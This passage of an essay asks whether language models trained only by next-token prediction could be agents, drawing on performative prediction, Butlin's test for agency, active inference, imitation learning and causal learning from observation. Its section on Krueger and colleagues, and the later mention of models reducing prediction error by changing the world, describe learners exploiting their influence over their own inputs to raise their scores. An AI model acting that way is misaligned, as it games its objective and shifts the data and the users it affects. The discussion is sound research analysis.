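The optimal model exaggerates the coin's bias. Its predictions are less accurate about the current coin, but they make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which more than makes up for the inaccuracy. Repeated retraining doesn't find this solution. It goes from 0.20 to 0.24 to 0.248 and settles at 0.25, because each round fits the latest data as if the model's predictions hadn't affected them.

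Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles like this when the loss function is suitably curved and the model's influence is weak enough. Otherwise it may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to a wide class of learning methods that update as data arrive.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, applies the idea to language models. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of each new corpus comes from the latest model and the rest from people. If $P^*$ is the distribution of human text and $P_t$ the model's distribution after $t$ rounds, a perfectly trained successor satisfies

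$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*)$$

Suppose people follow "gift" with "card" 60 percent of the time, and the first model gives it 40 percent. If half of each new corpus is model-written, the next three models give 50, 55 and 57.5 percent. If nine tenths is model-written, they give 42, 43.8 and 45.4 percent, a slower move towards 60. Progress is slower still if developers keep all the old data. If they add equal amounts of human and model text each round, the total number of rounds must grow about a hundredfold to cut the error to a tenth.

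The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes an earlier result that guaranteed convergence only if the share of generated text was small enough. Hardt's result allows any share below 100 percent, but it assumes unlimited data and perfect training at every round. It also assumes that human writing stays the same, which is doubtful if people pick up habits from the models they use. With no human text, the model in Hardt's equation does not change, but real models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose rare patterns altogether.

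When a corpus includes model-written text, exaggeration could lower a model's loss, as with the coin. In the half-and-half case, a model that gave "card" 80 percent would make the next corpus more repetitive, with "card" following "gift" 70 percent of the time. Its loss on that corpus would be 0.639 nats, compared with 0.673 for a model that gave "card" 60 percent. Retraining still ends at 60 percent, because each round fits the model to existing text, and the best fit is the actual frequency in that text.

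### When an outer loop gives the credit

The protection comes from the learning rule, so changing the rule can remove it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this on learners that could improve their scores by changing their own inputs. In the paper, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner wouldn't learn it even with plenty of capacity and training.

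In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error on the second number and removes 1 from the error on the first. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this.

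The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner whose second prediction has drifted above 0.5 gets an easier first number and a better score, so the outer loop copies it. Large populations often ended up making this mistake, although the loss function had not changed. More frequent copying also made the mistake more common. In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop made predictions more accurate but also shifted users' interests faster and further.

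A second test showed that this can happen without an outer loop. The learner could cooperate, which reduced its current reward by 0.5 but raised the next one by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should have ignored the later benefit. Q-learning with no outer loop still kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three runs out of five. Because it usually repeated its last action, it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher, and so it credited the current action with the benefit of the previous one. Pretraining on a fixed corpus can't produce this error, because the model's last output doesn't affect which passage comes next.

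Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that any change a learner makes benefits another learner. This worked in both tests but not in the news simulation.

Companies that build language models also have an outer loop, since they develop some models further and abandon others. If one line of models filled the web with text that its successors predicted unusually well, choosing successors by their loss could favor this behavior. This selection pressure is probably weak, because companies compare few models, and rarely, whereas the effect in Krueger and colleagues' tests was strongest with large populations and frequent copying.

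### Measuring influence in both directions

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, offer a way to measure how much a system and its environment affect each other. Empowerment is how much a system's outputs influence its later observations. Plasticity is how much its observations influence its later outputs. For outputs $A_1, A_2, \dots$ and observations $O_1, O_2, \dots$, with each output coming just before the observation of the same number, they are

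$$\text{empowerment} = \sum_i I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}) \qquad\qquad \text{plasticity} = \sum_i I(O_{1:i-1};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Each term is a mutual information, the same measure used for how much a cue is worth to a lineage of desert plants. The condition after the bar matters because a good prediction carries a lot of information about the next token, even though neither causes the other. All of that information came from the earlier text, so once that text is known, the prediction adds no information about the next token, and every term in the first sum is zero.

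A model in pretraining therefore has no empowerment. A better model would have none either, because Abel and colleagues show that no system has empowerment in an environment that does not respond to its actions. The model can have plasticity, since different text leads to different predictions, and more varied text can raise its plasticity but not its empowerment. If the corpus were a single document, plasticity would also be zero by this definition, because the observations could never have been different.

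In the choice between A and B, the output fully determines the next input. A system that picks A 80 percent of the time has an empowerment of 0.72 bits, and one that picks each option half the time has the maximum, 1 bit. With the same weights, the predictor has zero empowerment during training and 0.72 bits when people use it to make the choice. Empowerment measures whether a system has an influence, and a system can have it without having learned to use that influence.

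Abel and colleagues also prove that a system can't maximize both its influence on its environment and the environment's influence on it over the same period. They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse has nothing to learn from it. Pretraining is like staying in the first room, because the model learns from text that its predictions don't affect.

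### The biological models lack influence too

Abel and colleagues suggest that something is an agent only if it has both plasticity and empowerment. By that standard, the animals in Turner and colleagues' model and in Dridi and Lehmann's aren't agents. They have plasticity but no empowerment, since nothing they do affects what they meet next. Their position resembles a bandit problem, in which each action earns a reward but leaves the situation unchanged.

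The basic case for cognition rests on mathematical models that show when variety favours using cues and learning. These models do not require an agent's outputs to influence its later inputs, so the absence of that influence from pretraining is not a reason to deny that varied text exerts the same kind of pressure.

The models simplify by leaving out influence, which the evolution of actual nervous systems may have depended on. They show that variety and scoring can be enough for some capacities to evolve, but they don't show whether influence helped animals evolve them.

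The capacities are also limited, since no animal in either model could evolve anything like the can-collecting robot's habit of returning to recharge, which is useful only as a means to an end.

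## Does training without consequences produce a different kind of system?

Suppose the can-collecting robot has finished its reinforcement learning and goes back to recharge whenever its battery is low. A developer records thousands of its shifts, trains a second system to predict what the robot did in each state, and lets this predictor control an identical robot. The second robot also goes back when its battery is low, and someone watching the two couldn't tell them apart.

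Butlin discusses mimics of this kind and concludes that they aren't agents, although the systems they copy are. The original recharges because recharging led to more cans later, while the mimic recharges because it was trained to copy the original, and that training didn't depend on how many cans either of them collected. If Butlin is right, a language model could write exactly like people who pursue goals without having any goals itself.

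Other arguments reach similar conclusions but differ on whether a predictor lacks cognition altogether, has cognition but no goals, or lacks only an agent's history.

### Butlin's test for agency

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that action is behaviour governed by thought. In Butlin's example, a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking. For Dretske, the bird now believes there are red pellets in front of it, and its pecking is an action. The connection has to come from learning, because otherwise a thermostat's behaviour would count as action too, since it has an internal state that occurs at low temperatures and switches on the heating.

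AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, passes Dretske's test. In training, it assigned a probability to each of 1,000 labels for an image, and the software then adjusted its weights based on the correct label. It developed a pattern of internal activity that correlates with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, the pattern now causes it to answer "panda". Butlin considers this a fault in the theory. AlexNet has a function but pursues no goal, and many things with functions, such as hearts, aren't agents.

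Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Nobody told DQN the right move. A move that didn't change the score could still be the only way to reach a part of the game with points available, so DQN had to give moves credit for points that came later. It did this by Q-learning, the method by which the learner in the earlier example came to prefer B to A.

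Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

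The second condition concerns the learning as well as the behaviour, and this is what excludes the mimic.

| System | Did it learn its responses? | Are they useful for what they lead to? | Was the learning sensitive to that? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | No | No | No |
| Robot programmed to cross one particular maze | No | Yes | It didn't learn | No |
| Mimic of a game player | Yes | Yes | No | No |
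| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model with pretraining only | Yes | Sometimes, in use | No | No |

A pretrained language model fails the second condition because its outputs in training never change its later inputs. Butlin adds that it would also need some way to evaluate whole sequences. Some translation systems look ahead by drafting several sentences and comparing their probabilities before producing one. Butlin doesn't count these systems as agents, because the whole sentence is a single output and the system doesn't choose it for its effect on later inputs. A pretrained model might learn to look ahead internally in a similar way, but Butlin still wouldn't count it as an agent if it did so only to predict the next word.

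This argument doesn't rule out cognition. AlexNet still meets Dretske's conditions, so by Dretske's standard it has beliefs about pandas, and a language model would have many more. The argument relies on the judgement that image classifiers obviously aren't agents, and someone who doesn't share that judgement has less reason to accept the second condition. Butlin suggests checking whether the test sorts animals, plants and organs correctly, but leaves that for later work. The test may be too strict, since a bird that could learn which pellets taste good, but not a series of steps towards food, would apparently fail it.

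### Does the history matter?

One objection is that agency should depend on what a system is like now, not on its past. Butlin holds that DQN remains an agent after engineers stop training it, so both robots can be compared with their learning switched off. Suppose the developer fits better batteries, so that searches started on low power now always succeed. Two searches bring in 4 cans, while recharging and then searching brings in 2. With learning off, neither robot changes its behavior. If learning resumed, the original would eventually try a low-power search and find that it brings in more cans, whereas the mimic would keep recharging as long as the robots in its records did. But while learning is off, the two could have identical weights and differ only in their past.

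Butlin accepts this consequence. He thinks that the swampman, a hypothetical perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, wouldn't be an agent at first. The alternative is to judge agency by whether a system reasons just before it produces an output. Butlin replies that this can't separate AlexNet from DQN, because neither does much reasoning before it responds, even though they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

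This is a fair reply as an explanation of why a system does what it does. History may also determine what counts as a mistake. When the original robot recharges with its new battery, it fails at what it was trained to do, which was to collect cans, whereas the mimic makes no mistake by the standard of its training, because the recorded robot would have done the same. But predicting what a robot will do next requires only its current weights and its situation. Its history is evidence about the weights and adds nothing once they are fully understood.

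The mimic is also an easy case, because it copies a habit. People who write text often plan, and a model might have to follow their planning to predict what they write. Suppose the prompt is a transcript in which a skilled negotiator is about to make an offer. One way to predict the offer is to work out how the other side would respond to each possible offer and which response the negotiator would prefer. A model that did this would trace and compare consequences, although only to predict someone else's words.

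Butlin considers a similar case, a chatbot built on a model that can predict how a user will respond to each thing it might say. Butlin says such a chatbot could act instrumentally if it could also evaluate the conversations that might follow and use these evaluations to choose its words. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners that search ahead through a model of their environment can do something that can reasonably be called acting for reasons. So on Butlin's account, how a system selects its outputs also matters. The model predicting the negotiator still fails the second condition, because its training served only to make it accurate. But it resembles an agent internally as well as in its behaviour, and calling it a non-agent tells us little about what it will do if allowed to negotiate.

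### Is predicting the next token a goal?

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argues that predicting the next token isn't a goal, because the prediction has no effect on the tokens or on anything else in the world. He was answering Dwarkesh Patel, who had suggested in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, that this is the goal language models have. Sutton also favours John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and by that definition a system with no goals has no intelligence.

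Patel later suggested that next-token prediction is a kind of reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Early in training, a model predicts one token and the text contains another, much as a child tries to say a word and gets it wrong.

If the model's action is its whole list of probabilities for the next token, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true token, then maximising reward at each step is the same as minimising log loss. The match is looser if the action is a single guess that earns a reward of 1 when it is right. When one token comes next 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent, always guessing the first earns the most reward, but log loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 70 and 30 percent.

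The length of the horizon doesn't matter. A system that counted all its later rewards in full would still choose the same probabilities, because its choice has no effect on which tokens follow. Patel has shown that prediction can be described as reinforcement learning, but only for an environment that the learner's actions don't affect, which is what Sutton objected to.

Sutton's argument gives more reason to doubt that a next-token predictor has goals than to doubt that it is intelligent. McCarthy's definition of intelligence excludes, by stipulation, a system that understands a great deal but has no goals, but the environmental complexity thesis does not. A predictor could have at least some of the capacities Godfrey-Smith counts as cognition, such as memory and internal representation, without having a goal.

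Sutton also argues that language models imitate people who have a model of the world, without having one themselves. A model of the world would let a system predict what will happen, he said, whereas language models predict what a person would say.

Text records events as well as opinions. A program's code may appear with the output it produced, and a ship's log may include the next day's weather. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on Othello moves that came mostly from random play. Those moves didn't express anyone's opinion, but the model still formed a usable representation of the board. However, such a model may learn only what it needs to predict the records. Vafa's group trained a transformer on planetary orbits, and it predicted the positions very accurately without learning the law of gravitation.

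A narrower form of Sutton's complaint is more convincing. Sutton pointed out that when a chatbot says something and the user responds unexpectedly, the model doesn't change as a result. Patel objected that models do adjust within a conversation, for example when one abandons an approach to a mathematics problem and tries another. Pretraining on dialogue also corrects a model's predictions of both speakers, so the model learns how people respond to remarks, but it never learns from responses to its own remarks.

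However, the lack of change after a surprise can't distinguish predictors from reinforcement learners, because DQN with its training switched off wouldn't change either, and Butlin counts it as an agent. Sutton's ideal system keeps learning for as long as it acts, which is more than Butlin requires.

The two also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that nobody could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which humans share with other animals. Infants move their eyes and wave their hands without a teacher showing them how. If so, a child already knows how to act and learn from the results before copying a hunter, whereas a model in pretraining starts by copying.

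Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objects to inferring a system's nature from its training objective. He draws an analogy with evolution. A monk can take a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction. Alexander also cites a finding by Anthropic's researchers that Claude predicts where a line of text will break by tracking its place in the line with a helix in a six-dimensional space, which nobody could have inferred from the training objective.

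This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the objective that a predictor can't represent the world or reason about it. It's less effective against Butlin, whose claim is about what the training was sensitive to. The monk's ancestors survived or died because of what their actions led to, so on Butlin's account we would expect humans to have goals of some kind. The helix is a method for getting a prediction right, so it shows that training on prediction can produce unexpected mechanisms, but not that it can produce a preference about what happens.

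### Spencer's version and Dewey's

The environmental complexity thesis has two historical versions, which differ most on whether organisms influence their later inputs. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that internal complexity develops through "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations". As Seth explains, Godfrey-Smith takes this to mean that organisms bear the imprint of their environment's pattern. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that organisms solve problems by intervening in the processes that caused them. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *The question of correspondence*, calls this the most fundamental difference between the two. For Dewey, thought transforms external affairs and therefore also "the future course of experience", and Godfrey-Smith agrees with him on this point.

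Pretraining fits Spencer's description almost exactly. The external relations are those between words in the corpus, and the internal ones are in the weights. If "card" follows "gift" 60 percent of the time, training moves the model's probability towards 60 percent. Spencer also believed that states of mind often correspond to outside conditions, and the Othello model's internal board corresponds to the real one in a similar way.

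Dewey's version partly fits pretraining. In *Dewey's version*, Godfrey-Smith (1996) stresses the role Dewey gave to nature's balance between the reliable and the capricious. Text has that balance, but nothing in pretraining matches Dewey's idea of intervention.

Seth objects that Spencer's account needs a firm line between the inside and outside of an organism, which is hard to justify in biology. The line is easy to draw for a model in training because the weights and the corpus are stored in separate files, so Spencer's account may suit language models better than the organisms it was meant to describe.

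Organisms rarely adjust themselves without also changing their environment. *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments* (Bedau, 1996) illustrates this with a simulated world in which the food supply never changes and the creatures can only move and eat. They can't sense one another, but they still affect one another's environment because only one can occupy a site at a time. When one moves, it changes which sites are free for its neighbours, and their moves then change which sites are free for it. In pretraining, the model's predictions don't have even this indirect effect, because no other creature reacts to them.

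Only the strongest reading of Dewey, on which thinking must change something to count as thinking, implies that a predictor has no cognition. A more modest conclusion is that the same capacities would have a different function. An animal has a map of its territory to help it get somewhere, while a model has a representation of a street grid because it lowered the loss.

Godfrey-Smith prefers Dewey's version of the thesis, but his formal argument supports Spencer's because, as Bedau notes, the book's model of flexible responses treats the environment as fixed and has each organism face it alone.

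### The argument from active inference

Active inference, a neuroscience theory developed largely by Karl Friston, treats perception and action as two ways of reducing surprise. An organism can revise its expectations to match the world, or act to make the world match them. Surprise here is the same quantity as log loss, applied to whatever the organism observes. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, give the example of a fish on dry land, which is a very surprising situation for a fish and will kill it unless something returns it to the water.

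They call a creature that adjusts only itself Spencerian. When food runs short, it keeps slowing its metabolism until it starves. They conclude that it could survive only if it happened to live in a perfectly hospitable environment, and that it wouldn't be an agent in any biologically relevant sense.

A model in pretraining closely resembles this creature, except that it doesn't starve, because developers supply it with text and electricity however badly it predicts. So the argument that such a creature couldn't last doesn't apply to the model. But the model's surprise measures only how wrong its prediction was, and isn't also a sign of danger as the fish's is.

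According to *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024), genuine understanding requires testing one's models by intervening in the world. Organisms can do this continually because they have to predict and control what they will sense as a result of their own movements. The paper's published highlights add that purposeful interaction gives organisms "a sense of mattering" on which their later knowledge rests.

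The claim that nothing matters to a model in pretraining is easier to accept than the claim that nothing tests it, since no outcome is good or bad for the model except a better or worse prediction. The claim about testing is partly wrong for pretraining, which checks the model's predictions against the true next token trillions of times. But pretraining never tests a prediction of the form "if I do this, that will happen", which is the only kind of test that requires action.

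### Cognition as weighing what might happen

Corcoran and colleagues propose a definition of cognition using three imaginary creatures, each loosely based on a bacterium. The first keeps swimming while its food supply improves and turns in a random direction when the supply gets worse. The second also tracks slow patterns such as day and night, and can slow down before the evening cold arrives. The third can simulate the results of actions it hasn't taken. For example, if sunlight dries up patches of food, it can compare how a random turn would work out in bright and dim conditions before making one. They count only the third as cognitive.

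They say that it chooses actions by a quantity called expected free energy, which combines risk and ambiguity. For an action $a$ it can be written as

$$G(a) = D\big(q(o \mid a)\,\|\,p^*(o)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid a)}\big[H(o \mid s)\big]$$

Here $q(o \mid a)$ is the probability the creature assigns to outcome $o$ if it takes action $a$, and $p^*(o)$ describes the outcomes it prefers. The first term, the risk, is the divergence between these two distributions. The second, the ambiguity, is how uncertain the outcome would remain even if the creature knew the hidden state $s$.

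Suppose its preferences give finding food a probability of 0.9. It expects to find food with probability 0.6 if it swims on and 0.3 if it turns. The risk is 0.31 nats for swimming on and 1.03 for turning, so it swims on if both options have equal ambiguity.

The divergence $D$ is the same measure that appeared in the growth rate of the desert plants, but here it is used to choose an action. The creature's preferences are fixed, and it picks the action whose results it expects to come closest to them, whereas pretraining moves the model's probabilities towards a fixed text.

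A pretrained model may well have something like $q(o \mid a)$, since it can continue a story whether a character turns left or right. Pretraining gives it nothing like $p^*$, but a prompt can describe an outcome that somebody wants. Whether the model meets this definition of cognition therefore depends on what it can do with such a prompt, which has to be found by experiment rather than inferred from its training history.

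The definition is also much narrower than Godfrey-Smith's. Turner's jellyfish, which flees when a touch is strong enough, wouldn't qualify. If Corcoran and colleagues are right, the mathematics of cue use explains how organisms came to respond flexibly, but cognition needs a further explanation.

### Could enough variety replace action?

More recent work in this tradition stresses the order of learning. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that humans first acquire a model of the physical and social world by interacting with it, then attach language to that model. Robots built on language models instead start with language and attach vision and movement to it.

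The paper calls training passive when someone other than the learner selects the data. This differs slightly from having no effect on the world, because a model that chose its own reading would be active by this definition without changing any text. Similarly, an animal that walks to another field affects what it observes next, though Godfrey-Smith doesn't count walking as changing the environment.

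Some of the paper's own evidence makes individual interaction look less important. In one experiment, researchers held a worm still and recorded 109 of its neurons. The neurons' activity fell into patterns that matched seven kinds of movement, including crawling forward and reversing, even though the worm got no feedback from movement. The navigation system in mammals is also largely in place before an animal explores, and experience then calibrates it. Much of an animal's model thus seems to come from evolution. Action mattered in evolution because ancestors survived by what they did, but an individual doesn't have to build the whole model through its own actions.

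Even supporters of active inference disagree. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, conclude that language models fit the theory except that they lack a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results. They expected this loop to close soon, and one consequence they considered was that models would start to reduce their prediction errors by changing the world. Alec Tschantz replied on the Alignment Forum that in a sense the loop is already closed. A model in use reads from its context window and writes to it, and so does the user, who is part of the model's environment. By asking a question, the model can get the user to supply the text it needs.

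Tschantz is right about models in use, but a closed loop wouldn't by itself give a model the drive that Kulveit and colleagues describe. When models influence their own later training text, ordinary retraining doesn't reward them for making that text more predictable. The drive would develop only if training rewarded such effects.

In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) address most directly whether variety could make up for missing consequences. Although they believe that understanding begins with action, they allow that agency may be unnecessary if the data are large and diverse enough, because the data could contain every relevant contingency. But they also argue that a system trained only on what people have produced may be unable to get beyond what people know and express, since it can't run experiments of its own.

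The limit applies to facts that nobody has recorded. It's less clear whether it applies to conclusions that follow from recorded facts, because a reader can work out things that no single author knew. The concession depends on what the data contain. A corpus may describe an enormous number of actions and their results, but other people chose those actions, often for reasons that the text leaves out.

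## Can a learner that only observes learn how to act?

An experiment on kittens suggests that a learner that only observes can't learn how to act. Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day, for a total of 9 to 63 hours. One kitten in each pair walked, and a linkage moved the other's carrier along an equivalent path, so both saw much the same thing. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but the carried ones showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

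*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up experiment in which each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. Each kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used for walking and failed with the other. This makes weakness or fear a less likely explanation for the failures, since either alone should have made the kitten fail with both eyes.

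Held's experiments on people had similar results. People wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways learned to compensate if they walked around, but not if an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. They didn't compensate even when they controlled the wheelchair themselves. Held's group concluded that people have to practise the particular skill that needs correcting.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results, and some found that people could adapt without moving. One group suspected that the carried kittens had simply paid less attention. It gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. The kittens that paid more attention learned to judge depth even though they couldn't walk, while less attentive kittens with similar exposure to light did not. The kittens that watched toy cars are the better counterexample, because the go-cart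 drivers controlled their own movement. According to Bermejo and colleagues, researchers at the time came to agree that self-produced movement helps people adapt but isn't essential.

A carried kitten also had less to learn from than a reader does. It saw the view change but had no record of the steps that changed it, whereas text often describes both an action and its result.

### Learning from other people's experiments

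*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a system could learn to experiment from such records. In each episode, the system faced a new network of five variables, in which changing one variable might raise or lower others. It had five steps to set variables to values it chose and observe the effects. It then had to make one particular variable as large as possible.

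During training, the system learned only to copy an expert program, by predicting its next action. The program tried each variable in turn, worked out the network from the results and chose the best action. As in pretraining, the system's own outputs had no effect on the training records.

D never affected E in the training records, even through other variables, but it was the main influence on E in the test episodes. Suppose that raising B by 1 raises E by 0.5, while raising D by 1 raises E by 2. A system that had learned that D can't raise E would choose B. The trained system earned close to the highest possible reward in these episodes, so it was using the results of its own experiments. Its choices also matched the expert's more closely than did those of several simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had come before the highest value of E.

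A harder version had ten variables and a signal showing which five mattered. The system learned to test each of those five once and leave the others alone, and it did this even with sets of five that had never come up in training.

This works because the expert's routine is guaranteed to reveal the network. Once the system has carried out the same routine, its history contains enough information to find the best action, and predicting the expert's next move means working out that action. The system must still be able to experiment when it is tested, as Lampinen and colleagues found that just observing the variables was not enough. They also found that success on new networks depended on how varied the training networks were.

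Their results answer a common objection, associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that a system trained on passively collected data can learn only correlations. The objection holds if the data contain only observations. But a report of a drug trial is evidence of the drug's effects, even for a reader who did not run the trial. A corpus contains many such reports, often with explanations of the results.

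Explanations made a large difference for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had only been pretrained. Lampinen and colleagues had it play a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. The player earns a reward for picking an object that is unique in one of these features, but isn't told which feature matters. To find out, the player can alter an object to make it unique in one feature, then pick it and see whether a reward follows.

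The prompt contained four example games, and the important feature in each was always one of the same two out of three. Chinchilla then played a game that depended on the third. It succeeded when the examples included explanations and written reasoning, but not without them. The researchers had also selected examples that worked well for the two familiar features, so a less carefully chosen prompt might not have worked.

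Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. Their networks were small and learned from an expert that always experimented well. A corpus includes many people who experiment badly or not at all, and a model trained to predict all of them is not especially likely to imitate the careful ones unless prompted to.

### When the expert knows something the learner doesn't

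Lampinen's expert knew nothing about the network at first, so everything that guided its choices appeared in the record. But people often act on knowledge they never write down. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead a system that imitates people.

A prize is equally likely to be in box 1 or box 2, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box. A model learns from many records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Opening either box always reveals a prize in these records.

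The model's predictions about the expert are perfect. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random, because it predicts that the expert is equally likely to open either one. It then treats its own guess as the expert's informed choice and predicts a prize with certainty, but half the time it finds a frog.

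The error is easier to see in symbols. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that someone opens. There are two ways to calculate the chance of a prize:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) \qquad\qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

The left formula is correct for the expert's choices, which are evidence about where the prize is. The right formula is for the model's own choices, and its $do(a)$ marks the action as an intervention. An intervention provides no evidence about where the prize already was, so the probabilities of $\theta$ stay at one half. If the expert picks the correct box 90 percent of the time, the left formula gives 0.9 and the right formula gives 0.5.

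The same thing can happen when a model generates text. An encyclopedia entry that gives the year of a battle is good evidence of the year, because its author probably looked it up. A model that hasn't learned the year may write a plausible one. If it then treats its own sentence as equally good evidence, it will continue as though the year were correct.

Learning by observation works if the learner can see whatever the expert relied on, or infer it from a detailed enough observation. Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues recommend training the learner to treat its own outputs as interventions, by using a different error signal for them. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this method needs an expert available during training, which a fixed corpus can't provide.

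### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Even a learner that sees everything the expert sees will sometimes make a mistake the expert would not have made. For example, a learner driver who has only watched recordings of good driving knows what to do in the middle of the road. After drifting onto the verge, the driver is more likely to make another mistake, because the recordings rarely show that situation.

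Suppose a learner goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert encounters. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that over $T$ steps, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$, if each bad step adds a loss of at most 1. If the learner could always recover at once, the difference would be only about $T\varepsilon$.

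The table compares a learner that recovers immediately from each mistake with one that gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Both have an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Steps | Expected bad steps, immediate recovery | Expected bad steps, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Without recovery, going from 10 steps to 100 raises the expected number of bad steps about ninetyfold. The growth slows later only because the number of bad steps can't exceed the total number of steps.

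Ross and colleagues' remedy is to train the learner on the situations it gets itself into. The learner drives, the software records where it ends up, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each place. The learner then trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. With this method, the learner's extra error grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, provided the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. The method outperformed earlier ones in a car-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

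This is still imitation, because the learner copies the expert's answers and earns no reward. But the learner's behaviour now affects which examples it sees, which never happens in pretraining. A pretraining corpus does include some examples of people noticing and correcting their mistakes, but a model may make different mistakes.

Critics of language models often argue that errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a passage of 200 tokens has about an 87 percent chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept the arithmetic but doubt that it shows a model can't plan. A model that is right 99 percent of the time at each step may have learned a good plan but make occasional mistakes in carrying it out. A program that checks the model's output and backtracks after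 an error could then correct those mistakes. They worry more that next-token training might fail to teach the plan at all.

### A choice that depends on the end of the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a path-finding task to show how that could happen. Several arms lead out from a central point, and each point has a number. The prompt lists all the links between points in random order, then the start and the goal. The model has to write out the path between them.

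Suppose point 7 is at the centre. One arm runs 7, 3, 9, 5 and the other runs 7, 8, 1, 2. The prompt lists the links 9–5, 7–8, 1–2, 3–9, 7–3 and 8–1, with the number nearer the centre first, and gives 7 as the start and 5 as the goal. The correct answer is 7, 3, 9, 5. During training, the model sees the correct preceding numbers when it predicts each number in the answer.

| Answer so far | Next number | Easiest way to predict it |
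|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | Work back from the goal: 5 follows 9, 9 follows 3, 3 follows 7 |
| 7, 3 | 9 | Find the link that begins with 3 |
| 7, 3, 9 | 5 | Find the link that begins with 9 |

Only the 3 requires planning. The later numbers are easy to predict because the training software has already given the model the 3. The model quickly learns to look up the next link, and then learns nothing more from these positions.

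That leaves the model one number per problem from which to learn the whole method of working backwards. The method takes several steps, and if any of them is wrong, the result is no better than a guess, so the model gets no credit for a method that is nearly right. If there were 10 possible operations at each of 5 steps, only 1 of 100,000 combinations would be correct.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models, including a large pretrained GPT-2, on up to 200,000 of these problems. The models learned the training examples perfectly but chose an arm at random on new ones, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, nearly all the models followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

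The models could solve the problem. When the training answers ran backwards from the goal, so that finding each number took only a simple lookup, even small models learned the task. Hiding the true earlier numbers during training also worked on some of the easier graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but didn't test, that stories pose a similar problem, because an author may have to invent a backstory before writing the conflict it later resolves.

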